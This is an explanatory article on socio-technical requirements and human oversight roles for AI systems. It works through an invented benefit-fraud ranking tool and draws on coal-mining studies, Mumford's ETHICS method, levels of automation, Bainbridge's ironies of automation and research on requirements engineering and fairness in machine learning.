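# Socio-technical requirements and human oversight roles in AI systems

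## Socio-technical requirements and human oversight roles explained

A *socio-technical system* is a technology together with the people, tasks, rules and organisation that shape its effects. When a hospital installs a program for reading scans, whether the program does good or harm also depends on the radiologists, their rota, the protocol for urgent cases and the patients. Socio-technical requirements set out what the whole system must do or be, including the people in it. Human oversight roles are jobs within the system, held by people the organisation assigns to watch the AI and step in when it goes wrong.

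*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as work that designated people do to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, fixed criteria or the law call for it. Oversight in this sense is deliberate, so it doesn't include a colleague happening to notice an odd result, which is useful but unreliable.

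### A tool for ranking benefit claims

Suppose a benefits agency pays 10,000 claims a month and suspects that some are fraudulent. It buys a tool from a software company. The tool reads the data on each claim, gives it a fraud suspicion score between 0 and 1, and sorts the claims by score. Caseworkers investigate the 500 claims with the highest scores. They review the file, may call the claimant in for an interview, and decide whether the payment continues.

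The software company is the *developer*, the organisation that builds the AI system. The agency is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts it to use. The caseworkers are *operators*, the people who run or supervise the system at work. The claimants are *affected persons*, people for whom the output has consequences, whether or not they use the system. These claimants don't use it, and most will never see it. Their children are also affected persons if the payment stops. One organisation can be both developer and deployer, and one person can hold several roles.

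The example is invented but realistic. The Municipality of Rotterdam's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch public register of algorithms, describes a model that gave each benefit recipient a score between 0 and 1. The city invited those with the highest scores to an interview, unless it had investigated them recently, and an income consultant then examined each case and decided. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Rotterdam no longer uses it.

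### What accuracy and speed do not cover

An engineer who thinks only about the software might specify the agency's tool in two sentences:

- The tool shall rank 10,000 claims in under ten minutes.
- Fraud shall be at least three times as frequent among the 500 claims at the top of the list as in a random sample of 500.

The second sentence sets a realistic standard. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes a model that scores requests for advance payments for fraud risk, and reports that it is around three times as effective as a random control group. Suppose 2 in every 100 claims at the agency are fraudulent. A random sample of 500 claims would contain about 10 fraudulent ones, and the 500 highest-scored claims would contain about 30. The tool would meet its specification, but about 470 of the 500 people under investigation would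 have done nothing wrong.

What happens to those 470 depends on factors outside the specification, such as the caseworkers' targets. If the agency expects each caseworker to close eight files a day, each file gets less than an hour, and a caseworker in a hurry has a reason to go along with the list rather than look for the innocent explanation. Gaube and colleagues include productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs among the obstacles to oversight.

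A claimant may be able to explain that a deposit that looks like hidden income was a loan from her sister, but only if someone tells her which deposit is at issue. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, external auditors in Rotterdam found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. Appeals raise similar questions about who hears them, whether payments continue in the meantime, and whether the appeals officer looks at the case afresh or at the same score that triggered the first decision. DWP lets claimants appeal "as standard", with no separate process for cases that its model referred.

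Loss of skill is slower and easier to miss. Caseworkers who for years see only the claims a tool has picked out get little practice at spotting a suspicious claim among ordinary ones, and new colleagues may never learn how. The agency needs that skill when the tool breaks down.

Finally, somebody has to answer for a wrong accusation. The caseworker signed the letter but could not see why the claim ranked so high. The developer understands the ranking but does not know about the eight files a day. The manager set the target but never opened the file. This is a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody has both the control and the understanding needed to answer for an outcome. Adding a human reviewer does not close the gap alone. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

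Organisations deal with possible harms of this kind through *risk management*. A risk is usually defined as a combination of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be. In this case, those are the chance of a wrong accusation and the harm it would do to a family. A risk management framework is a structured list of what an organisation should have in place to find, assess and act on its risks. A widely known one for AI is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It is voluntary and describes AI systems as inherently socio-technical. It does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, so the agency using the system decides, within the law, how many wrong accusations are too many.

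### From an omission to a requirement

A *requirement* is a checkable statement of what a system, or the people working with it, must do or be. Glinz (2025), in *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology*, uses the word more broadly to include the need itself, even before anyone has written it down, and treats verifiability as a matter of degree. The narrower sense is the useful one for the agency, because a need such as "Claimants must get a fair hearing" can't be tested as it stands, even if everyone agrees with it.

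*Elicitation* means finding out requirements from people, documents and observed work, including needs that nobody states unprompted. Glinz adds that it can involve reconstructing or creating requirements. At the agency, an analyst might interview caseworkers, talk to claimants at an advice centre, read a year of appeal decisions and sit beside a caseworker for a week. The claimants complain that letters never tell them what is wrong. The analyst times the reviews and finds that a careful one takes about 90 minutes, which no caseworker had asked for because none of them had ever timed the work.

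For the wording, NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist from the US space agency, is a help well outside spaceflight. "Shall" marks a requirement, "will" a fact or a purpose, "should" a goal. Each statement contains one thought. A requirement on staff names the responsible party and what that party shall do. Words such as "adequate", "appropriate", "sufficient" and "user-friendly" have to go, because no test can settle whether they apply. Two of the omissions at the agency then come out like this:

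Under Requirement 1, the caseworker shall give the claimant 14 days to answer a written list of the facts in doubt before deciding to cut or stop a payment. Under Requirement 2, the team manager shall put no more claims on the monthly list than the roster can cover at 90 minutes of caseworker time each.

To check Requirement 1, an auditor draws 50 files in which the agency cut or stopped a payment, looks for the list of facts, and compares the date of the letter with the date of the decision. Even one file with 13 days between the two dates is a failure. The check confirms that the claimant had a chance to answer, but it can't show whether the caseworker read the answer with an open mind.

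Checking Requirement 2 takes only arithmetic. A list of 500 claims at 90 minutes each needs 750 hours. If the agency has four caseworkers, each with 120 hours a month for reviews, they have 480 hours in total. That is enough for 320 claims, so a list of 500 breaches the requirement. The manager can shorten the list or find three more caseworkers. In either case, the target of eight files a day has to be dropped.

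NASA advises engineers to keep personnel and task assignments out of product requirements and put them in another document, such as the statement of work. It notes that sentences beginning "The operator shall" almost always describe operations. This separation makes sense for organizing documents, but an agency that negotiates only the product specification with its supplier has bought nothing that supports either requirement. The agency can fix this by deriving a product requirement from the requirement on staff, so that the duty stays with the caseworker and the software helps her keep it: "The case system shall reject any decision to cut or stop a payment that a caseworker enters less than 14 days after the date of the letter."

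### Kinds of human involvement

People use "human in the loop" for almost any arrangement with a person somewhere in it. The terms below are narrower.

| Term | Meaning | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | An output takes effect only after a person acts on it | No payment stops until a caseworker has decided the case |
| Human on the loop | The system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene | The tool sends interview invitations every night, and a supervisor follows the list and can withdraw any of them |
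| Operator confirmation | The system stops and asks a person to approve a specific action | The tool shows the caseworker one invitation and waits for her to approve it |
| Override | A person replaces an output with a decision of their own | The caseworker clears the claim that the tool ranked third |
| Emergency stop | A person halts the whole system | The duty manager switches the ranking off after a faulty data import has put every student at the top |
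| After-the-fact audit | A person examines finished cases for errors and patterns | Every quarter an auditor compares the rate of wrong accusations between districts |

A system with a human in the loop takes no action until the person responds, while a system with a human on the loop goes ahead unless the person intervenes. Operator confirmation is a narrow form of human-in-the-loop oversight, since the person only answers yes or no to a single proposed action. A caseworker who investigates a claim for 90 minutes and forms her own view is also in the loop, but she does a very different job.

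A supervisor on the loop who can neither override the system nor stop it in an emergency can only watch. An audit comes too late for a claimant whose payment has already stopped, but it can reveal patterns that no single file shows, such as wrong accusations being twice as common in one district as in another. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people monitor aggregate results and redesign or retrain the system. They add a compliance layer, in which officers enforce legal and contractual duties.

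The European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI list another approach besides the loop-based ones, called *human-in-command*, in which people decide whether, when and how to use the system. At the agency, the director has this role and can send the tool back.

"In the loop" also means little until someone names the output it refers to. In Rotterdam, an employee always decided whether a benefit was lawful, but the model helped determine who had to come to an interview, and being called in is already a consequence for that person. Amsterdam involved a person before that point. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's register entry for a tool it piloted in 2023, describes a process in which one employee first checks whether a flagged application is worth investigating, a second investigates, and a third decides. DWP writes that there is always a human decision, but it also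 mentions advance requests that are approved automatically, so the human decision covers only the requests that the model refers to staff. That may be sensible, as an approval accuses nobody, but the agency's specification ought to state this choice explicitly.

### Why an oversight role has to be specified like anything else

Suppose the agency now adds one more line, "A human shall oversee the tool," to its specification. This falls far short of the standards of Requirements 1 and 2 because it omits which human will oversee the tool, what they will watch, for how long, and what power they will have to act.

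Such a line leaves out much of what Gaube and colleagues say oversight requires. To monitor, a person needs the relevant information and must be able to notice the telling signs in it and interpret them correctly. To intervene, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the situation. For the caseworker, these conditions become requirements about people, time, authority and the interface. She must have handled unranked claims for, say, two years and still handle some every month, which also slows the loss of skill. Requirement 2 already covers time. She must have the authority to clear a top-ranked claim without a supervisor's signature. The interface determines what she sees when she opens the file.

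None of the four has an obvious answer, which is why the agency has to elicit them. The interface is the best illustration, because two real deployers settled it in opposite ways. Amsterdam designed its tool so that staff could see which data had led to the label. It combined this with work instructions and training against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. DWP withholds the score. The employee receives no risk rating and does not learn that the model produced the referral, and DWP mixes in control-group cases so that a referral alone gives nothing away. (It lists required training as "N/A", which at least fits a design in which staff don't knowingly work with a model.)

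A caseworker who sees the reasons for a high rank can challenge them, but they may also sway her. Hiding the score and the reasons prevents this, but then she can't notice when the tool keeps flagging people for a silly reason. Under DWP's design, someone else has to catch that in the aggregate data, and that person needs time, access and authority to do it.

Timing also links the two tasks. NIST's *Appendix A* lists who does what in the life of an AI system: designers document its requirements, people with financial, legal or policy authority buy it, and others operate and monitor it. If the agency leaves oversight to the last group, it will work out the caseworker's role after it has signed the contract. By then, the design has already settled whether the tool displays its reasons and whether it has a switch that the duty manager can reach. An analyst already sitting with the caseworkers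 to find out what the tool must do can ask them in the same week what they would need to contradict it.

Writing the roles down also reveals conflicts between them. When Gaube and colleagues filled in their own template for a hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and a risk that neither would take responsibility. The benefits agency could have the same problem if it copied Amsterdam's three-employee arrangement without deciding what each employee must check. The first may let a claim through because a second will investigate it, and the third may sign because two colleagues have already looked at it.

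## 1951–2000: Designing work around machines and dividing tasks with them

The idea that machines and the work around them need to be designed together comes from research on coal mining. In 1951 Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner on a fellowship there, published "Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting". Britain had recently nationalised its mines and was mechanising them, but productivity was not keeping pace. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalled that absenteeism averaged 20 per cent and men were leaving for factory jobs.

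### What the longwall did to the work group

Under the older "hand-got" method, two or three men worked a short stretch of coal and did every job in the cycle, from cutting to propping the roof. They chose their own workmates and set their own pace. Trist and Bamforth called this *responsible autonomy*.

Mechanical cutters and conveyor belts let mines work a single coal face up to 200 yards long, and engineers organized the men around this method. One shift bored and undercut the coal. The next moved the conveyor forward and enlarged the access tunnels, and the third shovelled the loosened coal onto the belt. Each man had one task. Machines did much of the preparation, but men still did the filling by hand. Trist, Higgin and colleagues later argued that this uneven mechanization strained relations among the men, which limited economic results.

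Workers later in the cycle had to deal with faults made earlier. If the cutters did a poor job, the fillers discovered it after the cutters had gone home. Neither the men spread out along the dark coal face nor their managers could see the whole operation, so the mines added intermediate layers of supervision, as Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, a podcast summary of the 1951 paper, explains. Trist and Bamforth described how the men protected themselves by forming cliques, looking after their own stretch of coal at a neighbour's expense, blaming shifts they never met, and staying home after a bad spell.

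Better pay or friendlier management would not have solved these problems, because they came from how the engineers had divided the job. Trist pointed to the Glacier Metal Company, where progressive personnel policies did nothing to heal the split between workers and management while the jobs stayed the same.

The same machinery allowed more than one way of organising work. Bamforth had gone back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found miners in the Haighmoor seam using modern equipment in largely self-governing groups, swapping roles and shifts among themselves. Someone was therefore choosing how to organise the work, even if the engineers thought they were choosing only a conveyor. Trist and his colleagues concluded that designers should look for the best fit between the social and technical sides of work, a principle that later writers call *joint optimisation*.

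The 1951 paper had no measured comparison to support this. *Alternative Work Organizations*, in which Trist and colleagues revised chapters from their 1963 book, provides one. It compares two longwall faces in neighbouring pits that used the same cutting technology and the same set of roles. The conventional face had 38 men in 14 separately paid groups, while the 41 men on the "composite" face shared one pay packet and rotated through the tasks.

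The conventional team spent 32 per cent of its time on work outside the production cycle, mostly clearing up what another group had left. Management paid extra for this work, so no group had a reason to stop leaving it for others. The composite team spent under 1 per cent of its time on work outside the cycle. Absence was 20.0 per cent on the conventional face and 8.2 per cent on the composite one. The cycle ran late 69 per cent of the time on the conventional face and 5 per cent of the time on the composite one.

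The conventional team produced 3.5 tons per man per shift and the composite team 5.3, but this overstates the difference because the composite face had a thicker coal seam and better haulage. The gap was still large relative to each face's estimated potential (4.5 and 5.6 tons), with the conventional team reaching about 78 per cent and the composite team about 95. However, the comparison covers only one pair of faces, and they differed in pay as well as organisation, so the figures can't separate the effect of working as a group from the effect of sharing a wage.

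A benefits agency could recreate the problems of the conventional coal face by giving one team a target for files read, a second a target for interviews held and a third a target for decisions. The first team could get through more files by writing sparse notes, and the interviewers would then spend their time filling in the gaps.

The Coal Board did not dispute the results, but it did not act on them. Trist thought managers feared losing control to the groups. According to *Socio-Technical Design*, by the Manchester professor Enid Mumford, the union had its own reasons, because group working upset wage negotiations based on the old job structure.

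### ETHICS: workers as designers

Mumford carried the idea into offices, where computers were doing to clerks roughly what the longwall had done to miners. Her method is called ETHICS, which stands for Effective Technical and Human Implementation of Computer-based Systems, as Mumford (1995), in *Effective Systems Design and Requirements Analysis*, spells out. It has fifteen steps, which fall into four stretches of work:

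- **Understanding the present system (steps 1 to 6).** The group asks why it should change anything at all, draws the boundary of the system, describes the existing work, and sets down key objectives, tasks and information needs.
- **Diagnosing problems (steps 7 to 9).** It looks for the places where work regularly goes wrong, measures job satisfaction, usually by questionnaire, and considers what is likely to change in the future.
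- **Choosing a design (steps 10 to 13).** It weights the efficiency and satisfaction objectives, compares ways of organising the work with technical options, and then designs the jobs in detail.
- **Putting it into practice (steps 14 and 15).** It implements the system and later evaluates it against the objectives.

At a benefits agency, a conventional project would choose the ranking tool and then write job descriptions around it. Before anyone bought anything, an ETHICS group would consider how long a careful review takes and the caseworkers' complaint that they never hear how an appeal ended.

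In Mumford's projects, which included Rolls-Royce, ICI, banks and hospitals, future users at all levels redesigned their own departments' jobs, and systems analysts advised them on technical matters. One of the largest projects was the design of XSEL, an early expert system that helped the Digital Equipment Corporation's sales force configure computers. Adman and Warren (2000) used an adapted version of Mumford's approach, in which the practitioners of a service carried out the entire design process.

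The method drew on principles that Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock Institute, had published in 1976. Two of them bear directly on oversight. One is that information should go first to the people who need it to act, so the caseworkers should see the agency's error figures before the director does. The other is that a group should correct deviations as close as possible to where they arise, rather than pass them up to a supervisor.

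Mumford acknowledged that little of this lasted. Companies took up socio-technical design in the 1970s, when labour was scarce, but in the 1980s they wanted to cut costs and it looked expensive and risky. Her account suggests that participation depended heavily on management's goodwill and the labour market. These conditions explain the decline without showing that the method failed where companies used it. However, the successes she lists are largely her own projects, and she reported the results herself.

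Mark Ackerman, a researcher in computer-supported cooperative work, argued in "The Intellectual Challenge of CSCW" (2000) that software may be unable to provide what a group's members need, even when the group knows exactly what that is. People's social behaviour is flexible and depends on fine differences of context, while software needs explicit categories and rules. He called this mismatch the *social-technical gap*.

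Ackerman's main example was a web standard for privacy preferences. People tell different things to different listeners, change their minds halfway through a conversation and sometimes stay deliberately vague. A program that reproduced this would need too many settings for anyone to manage, while one with few settings would get people's wishes wrong. Ackerman doubted that better technology would solve this problem soon. He recommended what he called first-order approximations, workable partial solutions whose trade-offs the designers know.

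One such approximation is the rule that the agency's case system must reject any decision made within 14 days of the letter. It protects a claimant who needs time to find a bank statement, but it also stops a caseworker from closing the file of someone who rings on day three, admits the overpayment and wants to settle the matter. The agency could add an exception that the claimant has to request and a manager has to log, but that would be another approximation, with its own room for abuse.

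### From lists of strengths to levels of automation

While the Tavistock researchers were studying work in the mines, engineers and psychologists in the United States were asking which tasks to give to people and which to machines, a narrower problem that their field calls *function allocation*. Its founding text is a 1951 report on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts.

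The report contains eleven short statements that engineers still know as Fitts's list. According to the list, humans are better than the machines of the day at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. The machines are better at responding fast and with precise force, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

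Several entries on the list, including pattern perception, are now out of date. The method of dividing work into functions and assigning each to the human or the machine, whichever does it better, has lasted longer. By that logic, the fraud tool should sort the 10,000 claims and the caseworker should judge the claimant's explanation. The same report urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they broke down, a warning that does not fit into the list.

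Such a list assigns each function to either the human or the machine. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology needed a finer division for undersea robots, whose operators on the surface had slow and poor communication with them. Their 1978 report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation. The right-hand column applies them to one action at the agency, inviting a claimant to an interview.

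| Level | Division of work | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to carry out | The caseworker chooses whom to invite, and the system posts the letter |
| 2 | The computer helps by setting out the options | The tool lists "pay", "ask for documents" and "interview" |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow | The tool lists all three and highlights "interview" |
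| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it | The tool shows only "interview", and the caseworker arranges it or doesn't |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The letter goes out when the caseworker clicks "approve" |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it | The letter goes out in two days unless she cancels it |
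| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did | The letter goes out and she gets a copy |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if asked | She can find the letter if she opens the log |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if its program calls for it | She hears only about invitations that the program classes as unusual |
| 10 | The computer does the job if its program calls for it, and reports on the same terms | The program also determines whether anyone gets an invitation this month |

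Level 5 is operator confirmation, which is how approval prompts in today's AI agents work. Moving to level 6 shifts the caseworker from in the loop to on the loop. If she is ill for a week, all the letters go out at level 6, whereas none would at level 5.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The scale describes how much the machine does. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, asked what kind of job remains for the person. Her five-page paper on the question, "Ironies of Automation" (1983), covers industrial plants and aircraft.

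"Ironies of Automation" argues that designers regard operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so automate everything they can. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. These tend to be the hard ones, and nobody has organized them into a sensible job. The two main tasks are monitoring whether the automatic system is working properly and taking over when it isn't.

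Taking over from an automated system requires more skill than routine operation, because by then something has gone wrong. But skills fade without use, and operators learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need a current mental picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring doesn't have that time when an alarm sounds.

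Operators also have trouble monitoring automated systems. Laboratory research on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for much more than half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, she has no sound basis for checking each decision and can only judge whether it looks acceptable.

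Bainbridge also pointed out that the early automated plants relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience. The most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

Automation may still make a plant safer overall. A system that fails once in ten years may do less harm than one that a well-practised person runs every day, even if the rare failure goes badly. Bainbridge also proposed remedies, including simulator training and periods of manual control during each shift. But her argument counts against designers' common reasoning that a weakness in the automation is acceptable because a human will be there to catch it.

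Some parts of the argument also apply to casework better than others. A caseworker with 90 minutes for a file doesn't have to take over suddenly, as a pilot might. The point about losing skill fits her work better, since she sees only claims that the tool has picked. The point about the difficulty of watching for rare events also fits better if the agency moves her from deciding cases to supervising a stream of them. Experiments on human reviewers have since tested both effects.

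### Two configurations of the same tool

By 2000 Sheridan was working with the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens on a model that took such effects into account. Their paper, "A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation", notes that a single number for the level of automation doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. It divides a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action.

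Designers then evaluate a proposed arrangement, first by its effects on people's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. Next they consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of wrong outcomes. The paper accepts high automation of the first two stages where the system is reliable, but advises against high automation of decisions where errors would have serious consequences.

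Suppose the benefits agency is choosing between two arrangements. Both use the same model and the same list of 500 claims.

| Stage | Review first | Stop unless cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The tool collects the data on each claim | The same |
| Analysing it | The tool scores and sorts the claims | The same |
| Deciding | A caseworker reviews the file and decides whether to stop the payment (level 1) | The tool selects "stop", and a caseworker has until the end of the month to cancel (level 6) |
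| Acting | The payment system carries out her decision | The payment system stops the payment when the time runs out |

A supplier could truthfully advertise "human oversight of every case" for either arrangement, but the results differ when time runs short. The four caseworkers can properly review only 320 of the 500 claims. Under the first arrangement, the remaining 180 people keep receiving their money, including perhaps 11 who are committing fraud. Under the second, all 180 lose it without a caseworker opening their files. If fraud is as common among them as in the rest of the list, about 169 of them have done nothing wrong.

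The second arrangement also changes what the caseworkers practise, from investigating claims and reaching decisions to looking for reasons to cancel an existing decision before a deadline. The new task is much closer to the monitoring job that Bainbridge described.

A level, like the phrase "in the loop", applies to one decision at a time. "Review first" is at level 1 for the decision to stop a payment but far up the scale for the earlier decision about whom to investigate, because the top 500 go onto the list without anyone choosing them.

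### The objection to levels

Sidney Dekker and David Woods, researchers on human error and complex systems, attacked this way of thinking in "MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?" (2002). The first half of the title is an old joke about Fitts's list, short for "men are better at, machines are better at". Dekker and Woods argued that both the list and the levels rest on substitution, the assumption that a designer can move a function from a person to a machine without changing the rest of the work.

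In practice the new machine creates new work. Someone at the agency now has to learn what moves a claim up the list, explain to a claimant why she received a letter, notice when a data import is faulty and persuade the software company to fix it. These tasks didn't exist before the tool, so no allocation of the old tasks could have included them. A level of automation specifies who selects and who approves, but not how the two sides keep each other informed or how a person redirects the machine when circumstances change. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask instead how people and automation can get along together. Nehemiah Jordan had made a related point in 1963, arguing that people and machines complement each other and that comparing them function by function is a mistake. Trist counted this complementarity among the principles of socio-technical design.

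Defenders of the levels can fairly answer the first charge by noting that the 2000 paper explicitly says automation changes human work rather than simply replacing it, and creates new demands for coordination. That is why the paper uses the effects on people as its main test. Defenders can also cite evidence that the levels have predictive value. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened people's performance when the automation failed, most clearly once it moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

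The criticism about coordination is harder to answer. A scale can predict that people will cope badly with a failure without helping a designer decide how they will be told about it. The levels help the agency see what happens when nobody responds, and it would be foolish to sign a contract without settling that. The agency also needs a separate requirement for who warns the caseworkers about a faulty data import, and how quickly.

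## From 2018: How AI teams find out organisational and social requirements

Fitts's list and the levels of automation both start from a task that someone has already defined. Teams that build machine-learning systems, which learn patterns from past data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, usually have to define the task first. A model can't predict an aim such as "reduce fraud", so somebody has to turn it into a quantity that the data contain, and that choice affects which claimants get a letter. From about 2018, researchers began to study closely how teams make such choices and what they leave out.

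### Five traps

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) criticised most research on fair machine learning for treating fairness as a mathematical property of a model. They argued that fairness is a property of a whole system, such as a court with its judges and procedures, and that researchers who leave out the rest of the system risk falling into five traps. Most of the examples concern software that scores criminal defendants for the risk that they will miss a hearing or reoffend.

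The *framing trap* is the failure to model the entire system over which a criterion such as fairness has to hold. A court tool may come with a guarantee that, at given thresholds, its treatment of racial groups differs by no more than a set amount. That guarantee no longer holds if judges follow only some of the scores, or depart from them more often for one group. The same could happen at the benefits agency. Suppose the tool flags 100 innocent claimants in each of two districts, which looks even-handed. Caseworkers clear 80 of them in the first district but only 50 in the second, where they have less time per file. As a result, 20 innocent claimants lose their payments in the first district and 50 in the second.

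Teams fall into the *portability trap* when they reuse a tool designed for one social context in another, where it misleads or does harm. Even two courts can differ too much to share a tool. Selbst and colleagues borrow an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity.

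The *formalism trap* is the failure to account for the full meaning of a concept like fairness, which can't be captured in a formula. Journalists at ProPublica criticised a risk score called COMPAS because its error rates differed between racial groups, and the company behind it replied that its accuracy was equal across groups. No one can settle mathematically which measure matters. In law, fairness also depends on procedure. An employer who fires a woman because of her race breaks the law, while one who fires her for another reason may not, although she loses her job either way. The agency therefore can't tell from comparing outcomes whether claimants had a chance to explain themselves.

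The *ripple effect trap* is the failure to see how a technology changes the behaviour and values of the system it enters. For example, judges who are given a defendant's risk score may defer to it because it looks rigorous, or resist it as interference. Sentencing has at least seven recognised purposes, and a score that measures only how dangerous someone is may lead judges to neglect others, such as rehabilitation and deterrence. Dekker and Woods had made a similar point about automation in general.

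Finally, the *solutionism trap* is the failure to recognise that the best solution may not involve technology. A team that starts with a model never asks whether it should build one. The agency might prevent more wrong payments by rewriting a confusing form than by ranking claims.

Selbst and colleagues recommend drawing the system's boundary around at least one social element as well as the technical ones, and accept that nobody can model everything. Their paper argues from examples, so it doesn't show how often teams fall into the traps.

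### How a business aim becomes a prediction target

Fieldwork gives a better idea of how this happens. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) drew on six months that one of them spent as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. One of its subsidiaries, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. These details are known as leads. The project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The meaning of quality then changed several times:

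1. The business staff had many views of what made a lead good, but agreed that it had to bring the dealer business. They settled on whether the person could get finance.
2. Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so the task became predicting which dealer would finance which person. Few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, and the data scientists said there was too little data.
3. The team turned to credit scores, which weigh heavily in dealers' decisions. CarCorp had them for about 10 per cent of its leads, and only as ranges that overlapped from one supplier to the next.
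4. Market analysis suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely. The target became whether a person's score was above 500.

Many leads fell between 476 and 525, on both sides of the line, where the model did little better than chance. The company looked for more data, decided against buying an expensive dataset that it could not try first, and halted the project.

Each change affected the borrowers. Almost everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer in the second version, but in the fourth, a person with a score of 490 might never reach one, even if dealers had lent to people like her before. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that the second version was fairer, because matching people to dealers based on past decisions would also repeat the dealers' prejudices. But nobody on the project debated these effects. The available data, the cost of more data and the business's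 needs determined the target. Passi and Barocas describe a single project, which they chose because the process was especially visible there, but they saw similar dynamics in others.

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) divides problem formulation into three decisions: what to predict, which inputs to use, and the "prediction universe", roughly the set of cases the model covers. The first decision is hard for the benefits agency because its records show what earlier investigators found rather than who actually committed fraud.

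Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claimants, 20 of whom are committing fraud. In the north, caseworkers checked half of the claims and found 10 cases. In the south, they checked a tenth and found 2. A model trained on these records will predict five times as much fraud in the north. Testing it on more of the same records won't reveal the mistake, because those records also reflect fewer checks in the south. Passi and Barocas warn that such tests measure how well a model predicts the label, which may differ from the truth. The agency could guard against this by requiring caseworkers to first investigate a random sample of claims from every district. An engineer who looked only at the model's test results would not see the need for this requirement.

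### Who sets the requirements, and what they leave out

At CarCorp, business staff and data scientists negotiated the target between them, and interviews with practitioners suggest that this is common. For *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists and concluded that data scientists made most of the decisions, including what the model should optimise and which data it should learn from. Vogelsang and Borg thought these decisions required an understanding of the business and its stakeholders' needs, which is a requirements engineer's speciality.

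Teams can also choose the wrong performance measure. One interviewee noted that if 10 per cent of records contain errors, a program that never reports an error is 90 per cent accurate. Similarly, a fraud tool that clears every claim would be 98 per cent accurate at the agency, where 2 in 100 claims are fraudulent. Another interviewee preferred *lift*, the factor by which a model beats random choice, because customers found it easier to understand. The agency specified a lift of 3.

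The interviewees also raised requirements that conventional software seldom has, such as explaining a single prediction or preventing certain characteristics from influencing it. One interviewee knew he would need about 20 of 100 items of data on each person, but not which 20, so he had to ask for consent to use them all. The legal department then told him that collecting the 80 he didn't use was illegal.

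Four interviews are too few to show how typical this is, but a larger international survey, *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023), found much the same division of labour, with project leaders and data scientists doing most of the requirements work. They usually record it in interactive notebooks, which are files that combine code with notes and results. Respondents complained of unclear goals, poor understanding of the business and customers who did not engage. Keeping requirements in notebooks probably makes engagement worse, because a caseworker is unlikely to open one and correct mistakes in how it describes her job.

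When practitioners do consider people outside the team, they often do so by looking at data. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners across 23 countries. Many got their fairness requirements by examining a dataset, noticing that it under-represented some group, and rebalancing it. This can reveal a shortage of records about young claimants, but not that claimants don't understand the letters. Some teams were more systematic. One included fairness in its planning templates and broke down its results by gender, age and region. By contrast, one interviewee considered a model fair if it was more than 80 per cent accurate. Teams often put model performance, deadlines and missing features ahead of fairness.

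The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of practitioners. It found that since about 2023, more companies have had specialised roles for responsible AI work, and many teams now look for bias while they are still formulating the problem. However, more than 120 of the studies report that companies give this work too little support compared with building and launching products. End users mostly influence the work indirectly, through staff such as user-experience researchers, and usually only after the team has settled the core features. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) likewise cites research in which business clients, rather than end users, dictated the requirements.

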